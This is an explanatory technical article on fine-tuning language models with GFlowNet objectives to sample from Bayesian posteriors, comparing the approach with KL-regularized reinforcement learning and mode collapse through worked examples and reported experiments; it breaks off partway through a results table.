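# Fine-tuning language models to sample from posteriors with GFlowNet objectives, and its uses for safe AI

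## Sampling from a posterior and maximizing a reward

GFlowNet fine-tuning trains a language model to produce many different answers, explanations or hypotheses, each about as often as the evidence warrants. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to produce whatever earns the highest score. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in 2021 for designing molecules and applied them to language models two years later. Some AI safety researchers want models trained this way because a system that considers several explanations of its evidence is less likely to act confidently on a wrong one.

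### Scoring a text and drawing one

A language model treats a text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "The" has probability 0.1 as a first token, "cat" 0.02 after it and "slept" 0.05 after that, the opening "The cat slept" has probability 0.0001. It is just as easy to sample a text by repeatedly drawing the next token according to these probabilities and appending it.

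*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a story that begins with a hungry cat and ends with a sleepy, well-fed one. The model can score any proposed middle sentence, such as "She ate a mouse", by computing the probability of the three sentences together. Sampling a middle sentence that fits the ending is much harder, because choosing even its first word with the right probability requires adding up, over every possible way of finishing the sentence, how well each leads to the ending.

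In Bayesian statistics, the prior is the probability of a hidden explanation before observing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. The posterior is the probability of the explanation given the evidence. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all explanations. That sum is called the partition function, or Z.

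Suppose a pressure gauge in a chemical plant reads far too high. If nothing is wrong, the gauge never gives such a reading, so that possibility drops out. Three explanations remain:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gauge | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Stuck valve | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Runaway reaction | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

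Here Z is 0.01, which is easy to compute. With text, the sum has too many terms to compute because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. We can still compute the score of any single explanation, its prior times its likelihood, but we can't turn that score into a probability or sample from the posterior directly. Researchers call such a posterior intractable. Hu and colleagues see chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its answer, as another case of this problem. The question and answer are known, but the reasoning that connects them is hidden.

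### What a maximizer does with the same scores

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase its average reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, a model that always answers "faulty gauge" gets an average reward of 0.006, while one that answers in the posterior proportions gets 0.6 × 0.006 + 0.3 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0046. A pure maximizer therefore ends up answering "faulty gauge" every time, which is optimal for this objective.

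Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the concentration proceeds in a simplified learner that picks one outcome from a list. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. So if two outcomes have the same above-average reward, but one has probability 0.5 and the other 0.3, the ratio between their probabilities grows.

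This drift happens only if some worse outcome keeps the average reward down. When every output earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so training doesn't correct any skew in the starting model. Hu and colleagues saw this when they asked a model for random integers and rewarded every valid one equally. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the model gave mostly valid numbers, but some still came up far more often than others.

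Searching for the single best text can also give a poor picture of what a distribution over texts mostly contains. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) points out that the most probable individual completion tends to be short, even where short completions as a group are rare.

### Two directions of error

Most of this literature measures how far a sampler is from its target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the target posterior and q is the distribution of the sampler's outputs, forward KL is KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), an average over samples from the target. Reverse KL is KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p), an average over the sampler's own outputs. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but they penalize different errors. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, explains this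 difference term by term.

The maximizer that always answers "faulty gauge" has an infinite forward KL, because it gives probability zero to two explanations that the target includes. Its reverse KL is only log(1/0.6), about 0.51. A sampler that divides 90 percent of its output correctly among the three explanations and spends the other 10 percent on one that the evidence rules out has a forward KL of only log(1/0.9), about 0.11, but an infinite reverse KL. Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" because it penalizes leaving out explanations that the target includes, while reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it penalizes adding explanations that the target excludes. A mode is a distinct region of high-probability outputs. For example, "the gauge is broken" and "the sensor has failed" are different strings in the same mode, and the stuck valve is another mode.

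Minimizing forward KL would guard against omissions, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that it requires samples from the target, which are unavailable. Summing over all the possibilities is also infeasible, since even 20 cities have about 10^18 round trips. Standard methods therefore use reverse KL, which needs only the model's own samples. Reverse KL also reaches zero only at the target, but in practice a model that has stopped producing some explanation gets no samples of it, and so no signal to start producing it again.

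Li and colleagues attribute mode collapse in reasoning models, the loss during training of all but one or a few modes, to reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they show that under common settings the target distribution is itself concentrated in one region, so even a learner that made no errors would collapse. Their point is more basic, because a better divergence does not help much if the target has only one significant mode.

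### Varied is not the same as calibrated

Coverage is the extent to which a sampler gives each mode of its target a fair share of samples. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. The gauge example shows how both differ from variety, with which people often confuse them. A sampler that gives each explanation a third of its samples includes every mode, and its answers are more varied than those of the true posterior. But anyone who reads its frequencies as probabilities will give a runaway reaction a 33 percent chance. If runaway reactions cause 10 percent of such readings, the sampler is badly calibrated. Its coverage is also off, since the faulty gauge gets barely half its fair share.

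A less visible failure can occur when a sampler matches its posterior perfectly but the posterior is wrong, because the prior and the likelihood came from a language model with wrong information about gauges. Better sampling can't fix this. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference without adding to the model's knowledge, and that they don't address miscalibration.

### Monte Carlo methods

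Statisticians have drawn samples without knowing Z since the 1950s. The crudest method, rejection sampling, draws an explanation from the prior and keeps it with a probability equal to its likelihood. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that this takes 1/Z draws on average for each one kept. That is 100 draws for the gauge, but for a long text under strict constraints, Z can be so small that the method never finishes in practice.

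Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one candidate and keeps revising it. Its best-known form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, proposes a change at each step and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two candidates' scores, corrected for how likely the proposal was in each direction. Z cancels in that ratio. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the algorithm always accepts a move from "stuck valve" to "faulty gauge" and accepts a move from "faulty gauge" to "runaway reaction" one time in six. Over a long enough run, the chain visits the three in the ratio 6:3:1.

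The difficulty is knowing how long to run the chain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, ran such a chain on language models by picking a random position in a text and rewriting everything after it. Their target was the model's own distribution raised to a power, which shifts weight toward texts that were already probable. They reported reasoning scores close to those of reinforcement learning, and higher on some tasks, but warned that the number of steps to convergence can grow exponentially. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, attribute part of the slowness to choosing positions at random, because the next token is nearly certain at most positions and rewriting there wastes the step. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later reported less encouraging results. With a small Qwen model, the procedure got 10.0 percent of 90 competition mathematics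 problems right, the same as ordinary sampling. On 30 newer problems it scored 13.75 percent, against 9.58 for ordinary sampling, but this was about the same as always taking the most probable token. Across these problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. The chain took ten steps for each block of text, and the guarantee of convergence does not cover runs that short.

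Sequential Monte Carlo builds many texts in parallel. At each step, the algorithm adds a token to every unfinished text and updates its weight, which is the text's score divided by the probability with which the procedure produced it. It occasionally resamples, copying texts with large weights and dropping those with small ones, so that computation goes to candidates that still look promising. Loula and colleagues tested this on Python code, database queries, goal inference and molecules, and found that small open models with this sampler outperformed models more than eight times larger. Methods whose outputs were closer to the posterior in KL divergence also did better at the tasks, which is some evidence that the quality of the sampling was responsible. The approach works best when unfinished texts can be scored usefully, so it helps little with an explanation whose flaw appears only in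 its last line.

### Paying for the search once

Both methods start a new search for every question. Amortized sampling moves that work into training. A network learns from many problems, then draws approximate posterior samples for a new one in a single pass. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) uses a strict definition in which a method is amortized only if a new input requires no further training and no additional approximation algorithm.

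Amortized inference gives up exactness. An MCMC chain that has not converged can run longer, but a trained network's error is fixed once training ends. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) divides that error, for one family of networks, into three parts: what would remain with the best possible parameters, what a finite training set adds, and what imperfect optimization adds. Unlimited synthetic data can shrink the second part, but a larger model or longer training is not guaranteed to shrink the third.

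Networks trained for amortized Bayesian inference can be badly overconfident even on problems from the same process as their training problems. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) trained and tested two networks on regression problems whose true coefficients came from a fixed set of possible vectors. With 5 vectors, ranges that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so in 98.0 and 99.9 percent of cases. With 50 vectors, the figures fell to 31.5 and 62.3 percent.

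A partial remedy is to treat the trained sampler as a proposal and weight each output by its score divided by its probability under the sampler, as in sequential Monte Carlo. This corrects the proportions among the explanations the sampler produces but cannot add any it never produces.

### GFlowNets and molecules

GFlowNets are amortized samplers for objects that a model builds step by step. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) was motivated by drug discovery. A chemist can send a large batch of candidate molecules to the laboratory, but the computer model used to choose them ranks them only roughly. If the batch contains only near-copies of the top candidate, they may all fail if the ranking is wrong. The team therefore wanted to sample each molecule x with probability R(x)/Z, proportional to its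 reward R(x).

They pictured the building process as a network of pipes. A flow of size Z enters at the start and splits at every choice, and an amount R(x) leaves at each finished object x. Inflow equals outflow at every junction. A policy that takes each branch in proportion to its flow then samples objects in proportion to their reward. In the gauge example, a flow of 0.01 enters. The first choice, between "equipment" and "reaction", splits it into 0.009 and 0.001, and the second splits the 0.009 into 0.006 for the gauge and 0.003 for the valve. The chance of sampling "faulty gauge" is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, which matches its share of the total flow. Training adjusts a neural network until its estimated flows balance, and it can use stored or externally supplied examples as well as the model's own.

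The same molecule can be assembled in different orders. A scheme that ignored this would favor large molecules merely because more routes lead to them. A GFlowNet removes this bias by letting flow from different routes merge as well as split. Language models don't have this problem because there is only one way to write a given string from left to right.

The team let each method generate up to a million molecules, with a reward that estimated how strongly a molecule binds to a particular protein. Among the 1,000 best, the average similarity between pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical chemical fingerprints, was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for MARS, an MCMC method. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 modes (distinct molecular scaffolds) with a reward above 8, and MARS found fewer than 100. These figures show that the GFlowNet searched more widely, but they do not by themselves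 establish that it sampled in proportion to reward. Better evidence for that comes from a small artificial grid on which the team could compute Z exactly. The GFlowNet came close to the target distribution there, and Metropolis–Hastings needed exponentially more samples to reach the same error.

### Why keep the less likely explanations

The safety motive comes mainly from Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the molecule paper. In his 2023 essay *AI Scientists*, he argued that many causal theories fit almost any body of data, that present training methods can leave a network relying on just one of them, and that a safe system should reject any action whose probability of major harm, averaged over the plausible theories, exceeds a small threshold chosen by people. In the chemical plant, an adviser that outputs only the most probable explanation reports a faulty gauge and recommends carrying on.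 An adviser that keeps all three explanations gives a 10 percent chance of a runaway reaction, which is enough to justify shutting the plant down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same case against predictions that ignore competing explanations, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds on it with a predictor whose training approximates the Bayesian posterior. This approach works only if the dangerous explanation appears among the samples. If its posterior probability is 0.1, twenty draws from a perfect sampler include it at least once with probability 0.88. If its posterior probability is 0.001, reaching the same 0.88 takes about 2,100 draws.

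## The GFlowNet training loss and its relation to KL-regularized reinforcement learning

For text, the balance of flows reduces to a single condition. Since no routes merge, the flow that arrives at a finished answer y is Z times the model's probability of writing y, and it has to equal the reward R(y). Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, turned this condition into a training loss. For an answer y to a prompt x, the loss is

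(log Z + log π(y|x) − log R(y))²

where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving that answer and log Z is an extra number, one for each prompt, that training adjusts along with the model. Earlier GFlowNet losses compared flows one step at a time, so the final reward took many updates to influence the first choices in a long sequence. Trajectory balance compares whole texts, and every token in a text gets the signal at once.

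### Zero loss means sampling in proportion to reward

If the loss is zero for every possible answer y, then Z × π(y|x) = R(y) for every y. Summing both sides over all answers gives Z = Σ R(y), because the probabilities sum to 1. The learned Z is therefore the true partition function, and π(y|x) = R(y)/Z, which is the posterior when the reward is prior times likelihood. This argument requires every reward to be positive, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In practice, a small constant keeps the rewards above zero.

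Take a model that answers the pressure-gauge question with "faulty gauge" 80 percent of the time. With Z at its true value of 0.01, the residual (the quantity inside the square) is the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the correct one:

| Explanation | Posterior | Model | Residual | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gauge | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Stuck valve | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.69 | 0.48 |
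| Runaway reaction | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.48 |

A positive residual means that the model produces the answer too often, so the update lowers the probability of "faulty gauge" even though that answer has the highest reward of the three. A reward maximizer would raise this probability. The update pushes the other two answers up equally hard, since the model gives each of them half its target probability.

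The accuracy of the residuals depends on the estimate of Z. If training had estimated Z as 0.02 instead of 0.01, the residuals would be 0.98, 0 and 0, and the two neglected explanations would appear to be sampled correctly. The same problem arises with large reasoning models, and there are two common ways to avoid learning Z.

### Losses that do without Z

Hu and colleagues used subtrajectory balance, which compares a text with its own beginnings. In their story about the hungry cat, the model could stop after "She ate" or go on to "She ate a mouse". A correct sampler produces these two sentences in the ratio of their rewards. Z appears in both probabilities, and so does the probability of writing "She ate" in the first place, so both cancel. The remaining condition is

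P("a mouse" | "She ate") × P(stop | "She ate a mouse") / P(stop | "She ate") = R("She ate a mouse") / R("She ate").

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over every pair of positions in the text. A text of 20 tokens has 210 such pairs, so the model learns which part of the text caused the error. This requires a meaningful reward for every beginning of the text. A language model can supply one by scoring each beginning as if it were the finished sentence, but a reward that only marks the final answer of a long calculation as right or wrong gives little information about the steps before it.

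The variance form keeps whole texts and estimates Z from a batch. If the model samples correctly, log R(y) − log π(y|x) equals log Z for every answer, so any variation in this quantity among answers to the same prompt is error, and the loss is its variance. In the gauge example, the quantity is −4.89 for the gauge and −3.91 for each of the others. Its average over the model's samples is −4.70, close to the true log Z of −4.61. With that average in place of log Z, the residuals become 0.20, −0.78 and −0.78, and the update again lowers the probability of the gauge and raises the others. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot used a version of the same loss for its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, with the batch's average score in place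 of log Z.

If all the answers in a batch are the same, the variance is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With four draws from the model above, this happens 41 percent of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore generate more answers per prompt than they need and discard duplicates.

### One training step

Hu and colleagues build each batch from texts sampled from the current model, texts sampled from a tempered copy of it, and texts saved earlier in training in a replay buffer. The tempered copy is the same model with its token probabilities flattened, so unlikely tokens turn up more often. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which turns 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 into about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15.

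The frozen reference model then scores every text to give log R, and the model in training computes its own log π for every text, including the stored ones, whose probabilities have changed since the model wrote them. Each computation takes a single pass over the whole text, which is much faster than generating it token by token. The residuals are calculated from these values, and the update changes the model's weights to lower log π where the residual is positive and raise it where the residual is negative, in proportion to the residual's size. The new texts go into the buffer, and the next step begins.

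Suppose the model's probability of generating "runaway reaction" has fallen to 0.0001. It would take 10,000 fresh samples on average to see that answer once. If the buffer still holds a copy, the answer can enter the next batch with a residual of −6.9, which produces a large gradient that raises its probability.

### Why stored samples remain usable

Most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models are on-policy, meaning they learn from texts the current model just produced. Their objective is an average over the current model's outputs, so texts from an older version come from the wrong distribution. The standard correction is to multiply each text's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. These ratios can be very large for a few texts and tiny for the rest, which makes the updates noisy.

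Trajectory balance doesn't require such a ratio. A correct sampler has zero loss on every text, so its average loss is also zero under any mixture of texts, regardless of their source. The mixture only determines which errors training corrects first. This makes off-policy training possible under two conditions. The source of training texts must give every possible answer some chance of appearing, because the loss doesn't constrain answers that never appear. The network must also be able to represent the target distribution. If it can't, some errors will remain, and the choice of training texts will determine where they occur.

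That choice matters a lot for rare explanations. For example, a second model could give the gauge a probability of about two thirds, the valve about one third and the runaway reaction 0.0001. Averaged over each model's own samples, the loss is 0.16 for the model above and only 0.016 for the second, although the second almost never samples the dangerous explanation. If the training texts contain all three explanations equally often, the losses are 0.35 for the first model and 15.9 for the second. A low training loss is thus weak evidence that a sampler covers its target. The theory helps little, because the error bounds in *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) depend on the worst error over all possible sequences, and the text itself describes them as often impractical for judging how close a trained model is to its target.

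### What KL-regularized reinforcement learning converges to

So far the comparison has been with pure reward maximization, but most reinforcement learning on language models includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The objective is

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is an ordinary score, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

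−β E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

where π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. The term β log Z doesn't depend on the model, so the objective is highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, and that happens only at π = π*. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity, which makes the exponent βr.)

The optimum has the form of a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains what this means for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof underlies variational inference, the standard way to fit a tractable distribution to an intractable posterior. In the gauge example, let the score be the logarithm of the likelihood and set β to 1. Then π* is proportional to prior times likelihood, which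 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that always answers "faulty gauge" gets −5.12 on this objective, while the posterior gets −4.61. The difference, 0.51, is the reverse KL of the always-gauge model from the posterior.

With β at 0.1, however, the target raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent gauges had shown the same reading. The runaway reaction is the only explanation that makes the reading certain, so its share of the target rises from 10 percent to more than 99.99 percent. β therefore sets how strongly the score counts as evidence, and the training procedure does not check whether the chosen value is sensible.

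Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the choice of a target distribution separate from the choice of a method for approximating it, since either can fail without the other. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β. Moreover, training rarely reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictive models safely, observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

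### How far the two methods coincide

With the reward R(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which Bartoldson and colleagues use, trajectory balance has the same target distribution as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. When trained on samples from the current model, the two methods also move a language model in the same direction on average. The gradient of the squared residual is twice the residual times the gradient of log π. The gradient of log π averages to zero over the model's own samples, so any constant in the residual drops out, and the average update is twice the gradient of the reverse KL from the model to the target. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) proved this for a broad class of GFlowNets. Log Z acts as a baseline in reinforcement learning, which is a number subtracted from the reward to make the updates less noisy.

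Hu and colleagues note that subtrajectory balance on text is equivalent to path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2017, four years before the first GFlowNet paper. When objects can be constructed by several routes, as molecules can, ordinary entropy-regularized reinforcement learning (which rewards a policy for staying random) favors objects with more routes, so researchers at first thought it was not equivalent to GFlowNet training in these cases. Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, removed this bias by adding a reward at each intermediate step. With that change, standard reinforcement learning algorithms matched or beat the established GFlowNet losses on several tasks.

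The equivalence on fresh samples also means that trajectory balance, like reverse KL, gives no signal about an answer the model has stopped producing. The advantage of GFlowNet losses has to come from elsewhere, and an experiment by Whitammer and colleagues suggests where. They trained samplers to sample directed graphs showing which variables depend on which, given 100 observations. With five variables there are about 29,000 possible graphs, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. They measured each sampler's distance from it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is zero when two distributions match.

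| Training method, five variables | Divergence from the true posterior |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy with probability ratios | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods perform about equally poorly, as the theory predicts. Training on exploratory samples makes trajectory balance hundreds of times more accurate but makes reverse KL less accurate, because its probability ratios add noise. The same pattern appeared in molecule generation. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from off-policy training rather than from the loss itself. However, these experiments used small networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained language model starts out assigning much more probability to outputs worth exploring.

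Fawkes and Hartford tried to remove the mode-seeking tendency by changing the loss. Squaring the residual δ gives the same penalty to an answer that is 1,000 times too rare and one that is 1,000 times too common. They showed that every smooth, strictly convex function of δ corresponds to some divergence, and that e^(−δ) + δ − 1 corresponds to forward KL. This function penalizes the too-rare answer by 992 and the too-common one by 5.9. On a grid with four modes, a sampler trained with this loss found all of them sooner than one trained with trajectory balance. They also fine-tuned an image model to draw only even digits. A correct sampler would draw each of these digits equally often, but the model trained with trajectory balance drew too many 0s and 6s. Some of the alternative losses brought the proportions closer to equal. All of these losses still require exploration, because they can penalize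 a missing answer only once it appears in a batch.

### When the target itself is narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues examine the shape of π* at the settings that people actually use. Z cancels when we compare two answers, which leaves

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

They give 0.001 as a common value of β. With this value, if two good essays are equally likely under the reference model and the reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.8, the optimal policy is e^100, or more than 10^43, times as likely to produce the first. Training toward this optimum in effect eliminates the second essay.

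When the scores are equal, the last term vanishes and the reference model's ratio survives unchanged. Say that a reference model solves a problem by a common method 30 percent of the time and by a rare but equally correct one 2 percent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. With a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum is:

| | Common method | Rare method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
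| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.680 |
| β = 1 | 0.526 | 0.035 | 0.439 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.937 | 0.062 | 0.0001 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | about 0 |

The ratio between the two methods is 15 to 1 in every row. Weakening the penalty removes the wrong answers but doesn't make the rare method any more likely relative to the common one, and eight attempts would include it only 40 percent of the time. Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the formula for the optimum, but not the ratio between equally scored answers.

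*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. The mathematics is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will practically never be sampled. Sinha and colleagues argue that the KL term only counteracts the pressure toward collapse, so preventing collapse depends on careful tuning. They propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to sampling in proportion to reward without a KL penalty.

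GX-Chen and colleagues tested their analysis by training a model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same score for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. Under their formula, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between the two answers. This explains why training didn't correct the preference, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse to one answer. Unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, the training dynamics must have contributed, as Sinha and colleagues would expect.

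Their remedy is to change the target. Among the answers that score above a threshold, the method finds the one with the highest probability under the reference model, then raises the scores of the others until all are equally probable at the optimum. In the example above, with β at 0.1, the rare method's score would rise from 1 to 1.27. After this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still got the format right. The gains on harder tasks were smaller. On open-ended chat prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.88 and 3.96 for two standard algorithms, and 4.14 and 4.62 for the two versions of the new one, but another measure of diversity did not improve.

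### Is GFlowNet fine-tuning a different paradigm?

Hu and colleagues presented their method as distribution matching, in contrast to reward maximization. That contrast is fair for reward maximization with no penalty, but much harder to defend for KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as "just distribution matching". The two methods can also target the same distributions, since any positive reward R in trajectory balance is equivalent to a score of β(log R − log π_ref) in the KL-regularized objective. A GFlowNet trained on π_ref exp(r/β) with β at 0.001 therefore has the same narrow target as KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and the better it learns that target, the less often it samples the essay that scored 0.8.

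GFlowNet training makes the target an explicit choice, and its users have often chosen targets that differ from the usual ones in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. For random integers, Hu and colleagues gave every valid number the same reward R and left out the reference model, so the target was uniform, and the trained model came very close to it. KL-regularized training with a score of 1 for each valid number would have kept the starting model's skew. For hidden reasoning, they set R to the prior times the likelihood, which corresponds to β = 1 with the log-likelihood as the score, so the evidence counts once. Off-policy training is a practical way to reach such a target, including the parts that the current model rarely samples.

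The reward can leave out the reference model when sampling integers because only a hundred or so outputs are valid. For long mathematical solutions, a reward based only on the correct answer would give equal weight to every string that ends in that answer, and nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Including the reference model in the reward keeps the text readable, but it also makes the trained model favor the correct solutions to which the reference model assigns higher probability.

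Whether those preferences are a problem depends on what the samples are for. If two explanations fit a gauge reading equally well but one was 15 times as probable before the reading, a calibrated sampler should produce that one 15 times as often. But a language model's 15-to-1 preference between two correct proofs mostly reflects how often people write each kind, so someone who wants a second, independent proof has good reason to change the target distribution.

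## The 2023 experiments that fine-tuned language models as posterior samplers

Hu and colleagues ran the first experiments with GFlowNet losses on pretrained language models. They tested models of at most 6 billion parameters on five tasks, ranging from generating random integers to doing arithmetic. For each task, they froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

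In three of the tasks, a text Z is missing between two known texts, X and Y. For example, X might be the film review "A deeply moving storyline", Y the label "subjective", and Z the reason "This review expresses personal feelings". The training data supply X and Y, and the model has to find Z. The probability that a language model gives to the right answer is a sum over every possible Z:

p(Y|X) = Σ p(Z|X) p(Y|XZ)

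Each Z's share of this sum is its posterior probability. The reward for a proposed Z is p(XZY), the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the three texts together. Apart from p(X), which is the same for every Z, this is the prior p(Z|X) times the likelihood p(Y|XZ). A piece of reasoning therefore earns a high reward, without anyone grading it, if the model assigns a high probability to the reasoning after the question and to the correct answer after both.

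When the task is to fill a gap in a story, the trained model receives both the beginning (X) and the ending (Y), because both are already known. In the reasoning tasks it receives only the question (X), and it has to learn from questions with known answers which kinds of reasoning lead to the right answer. To answer a new question, the trained model samples several chains of reasoning (Z), the original model samples an answer after each, and the most frequent answer becomes the prediction. This vote approximates Bayesian model averaging, in which every explanation contributes to the prediction in proportion to its posterior probability.

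The same samples can also improve the original model through expectation-maximization, a procedure from statistics. The expectation step samples Zs from the posterior. The maximization step fine-tunes the language model, by supervised learning, to give a higher probability to the texts XZY that contain those Zs. Because the language model also computes the reward, the posterior changes after each round, and the sampler would need more training to match it. Hu and colleagues tried only one round, and only on the film reviews.

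### Random integers

Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Its outputs had a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. If that figure is an average over the model's own outputs, a model that picked only three or four of the 101 numbers, equally often, would have about the same divergence. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to 9.75 × 10⁻⁵, while PPO left the distribution heavily skewed.

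PPO failed here because every valid number earned the same reward. Once all outputs are valid, PPO's expected update is proportional to the average gradient of log π over the model's own samples, which is zero. The GFlowNet loss still penalizes the skew because it compares each number's probability with its target.

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* acknowledges that supervised training on uniformly drawn numbers would have worked too, since samples from the target are easy to get here. Reinforcement learning can also work with a different reward. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. They rewarded each answer by twice the difference between its target probability and its share of the other answers in the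 group, so overproduced answers lost reward. For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave heads a 67.8 percent chance before training and a 4.1 percent chance after. The integer experiment therefore shows a problem with rewarding each answer without regard to how often the model gives it, and a GFlowNet loss is one of several solutions.

### Probable sentences and missing sentences

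Language models seldom produce their own most probable sentences, because improbable sentences are so numerous that together they take up much of the probability. Hu and colleagues therefore set the reward for a continuation Z of a prompt X to p(Z|X)^(1/T), with a temperature T below 1, which shifts weight toward probable sentences. The usual shortcut of applying the temperature to one word at a time gives a different distribution. Suppose a sentence can start with "A", which has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, or with "B", which has probability 0.4 and leads to one particular ending 90 percent of the time. The most probable sentence starts with "B" and has probability 0.36. With a temperature of 0.5 on whole sentences, it gets about 78 percent of the samples. With the same temperature on each word, it gets about 30 percent, because the temperature makes "A" even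 more likely as the first word.

One experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 short prompts from web pages. It sampled eight continuations of each prompt and measured the probability of the most likely one and how much the eight differed in meaning. At low temperatures, the fine-tuned model found sentences with higher probability than those from diverse beam search, the best of the standard methods, which looks for several probable sentences that differ from one another. With five times as much computation, beam search matched the model on probability, but its sentences were still less varied. For example, after a prompt about making hockey popular in Houston, beam search produced "That's why I'm here" and "That's why I'm doing this".

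This is good evidence that the sampler finds probable and varied text, but neither measure tests whether it produces each sentence with its target probability. Hu and colleagues could measure the distance to the target distribution for the integers because there were only 101 of them.

For the missing sentences, they used a collection of five-sentence stories and asked for the fourth sentence, given the other four. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on the whole training set, because the original model did not reliably give plausible stories a high probability. They then trained the sampler on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others:

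| Method | Similarity to the real sentence (BERTScore) | Coherence, rated 1 to 5 by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.094 | 2.7 |
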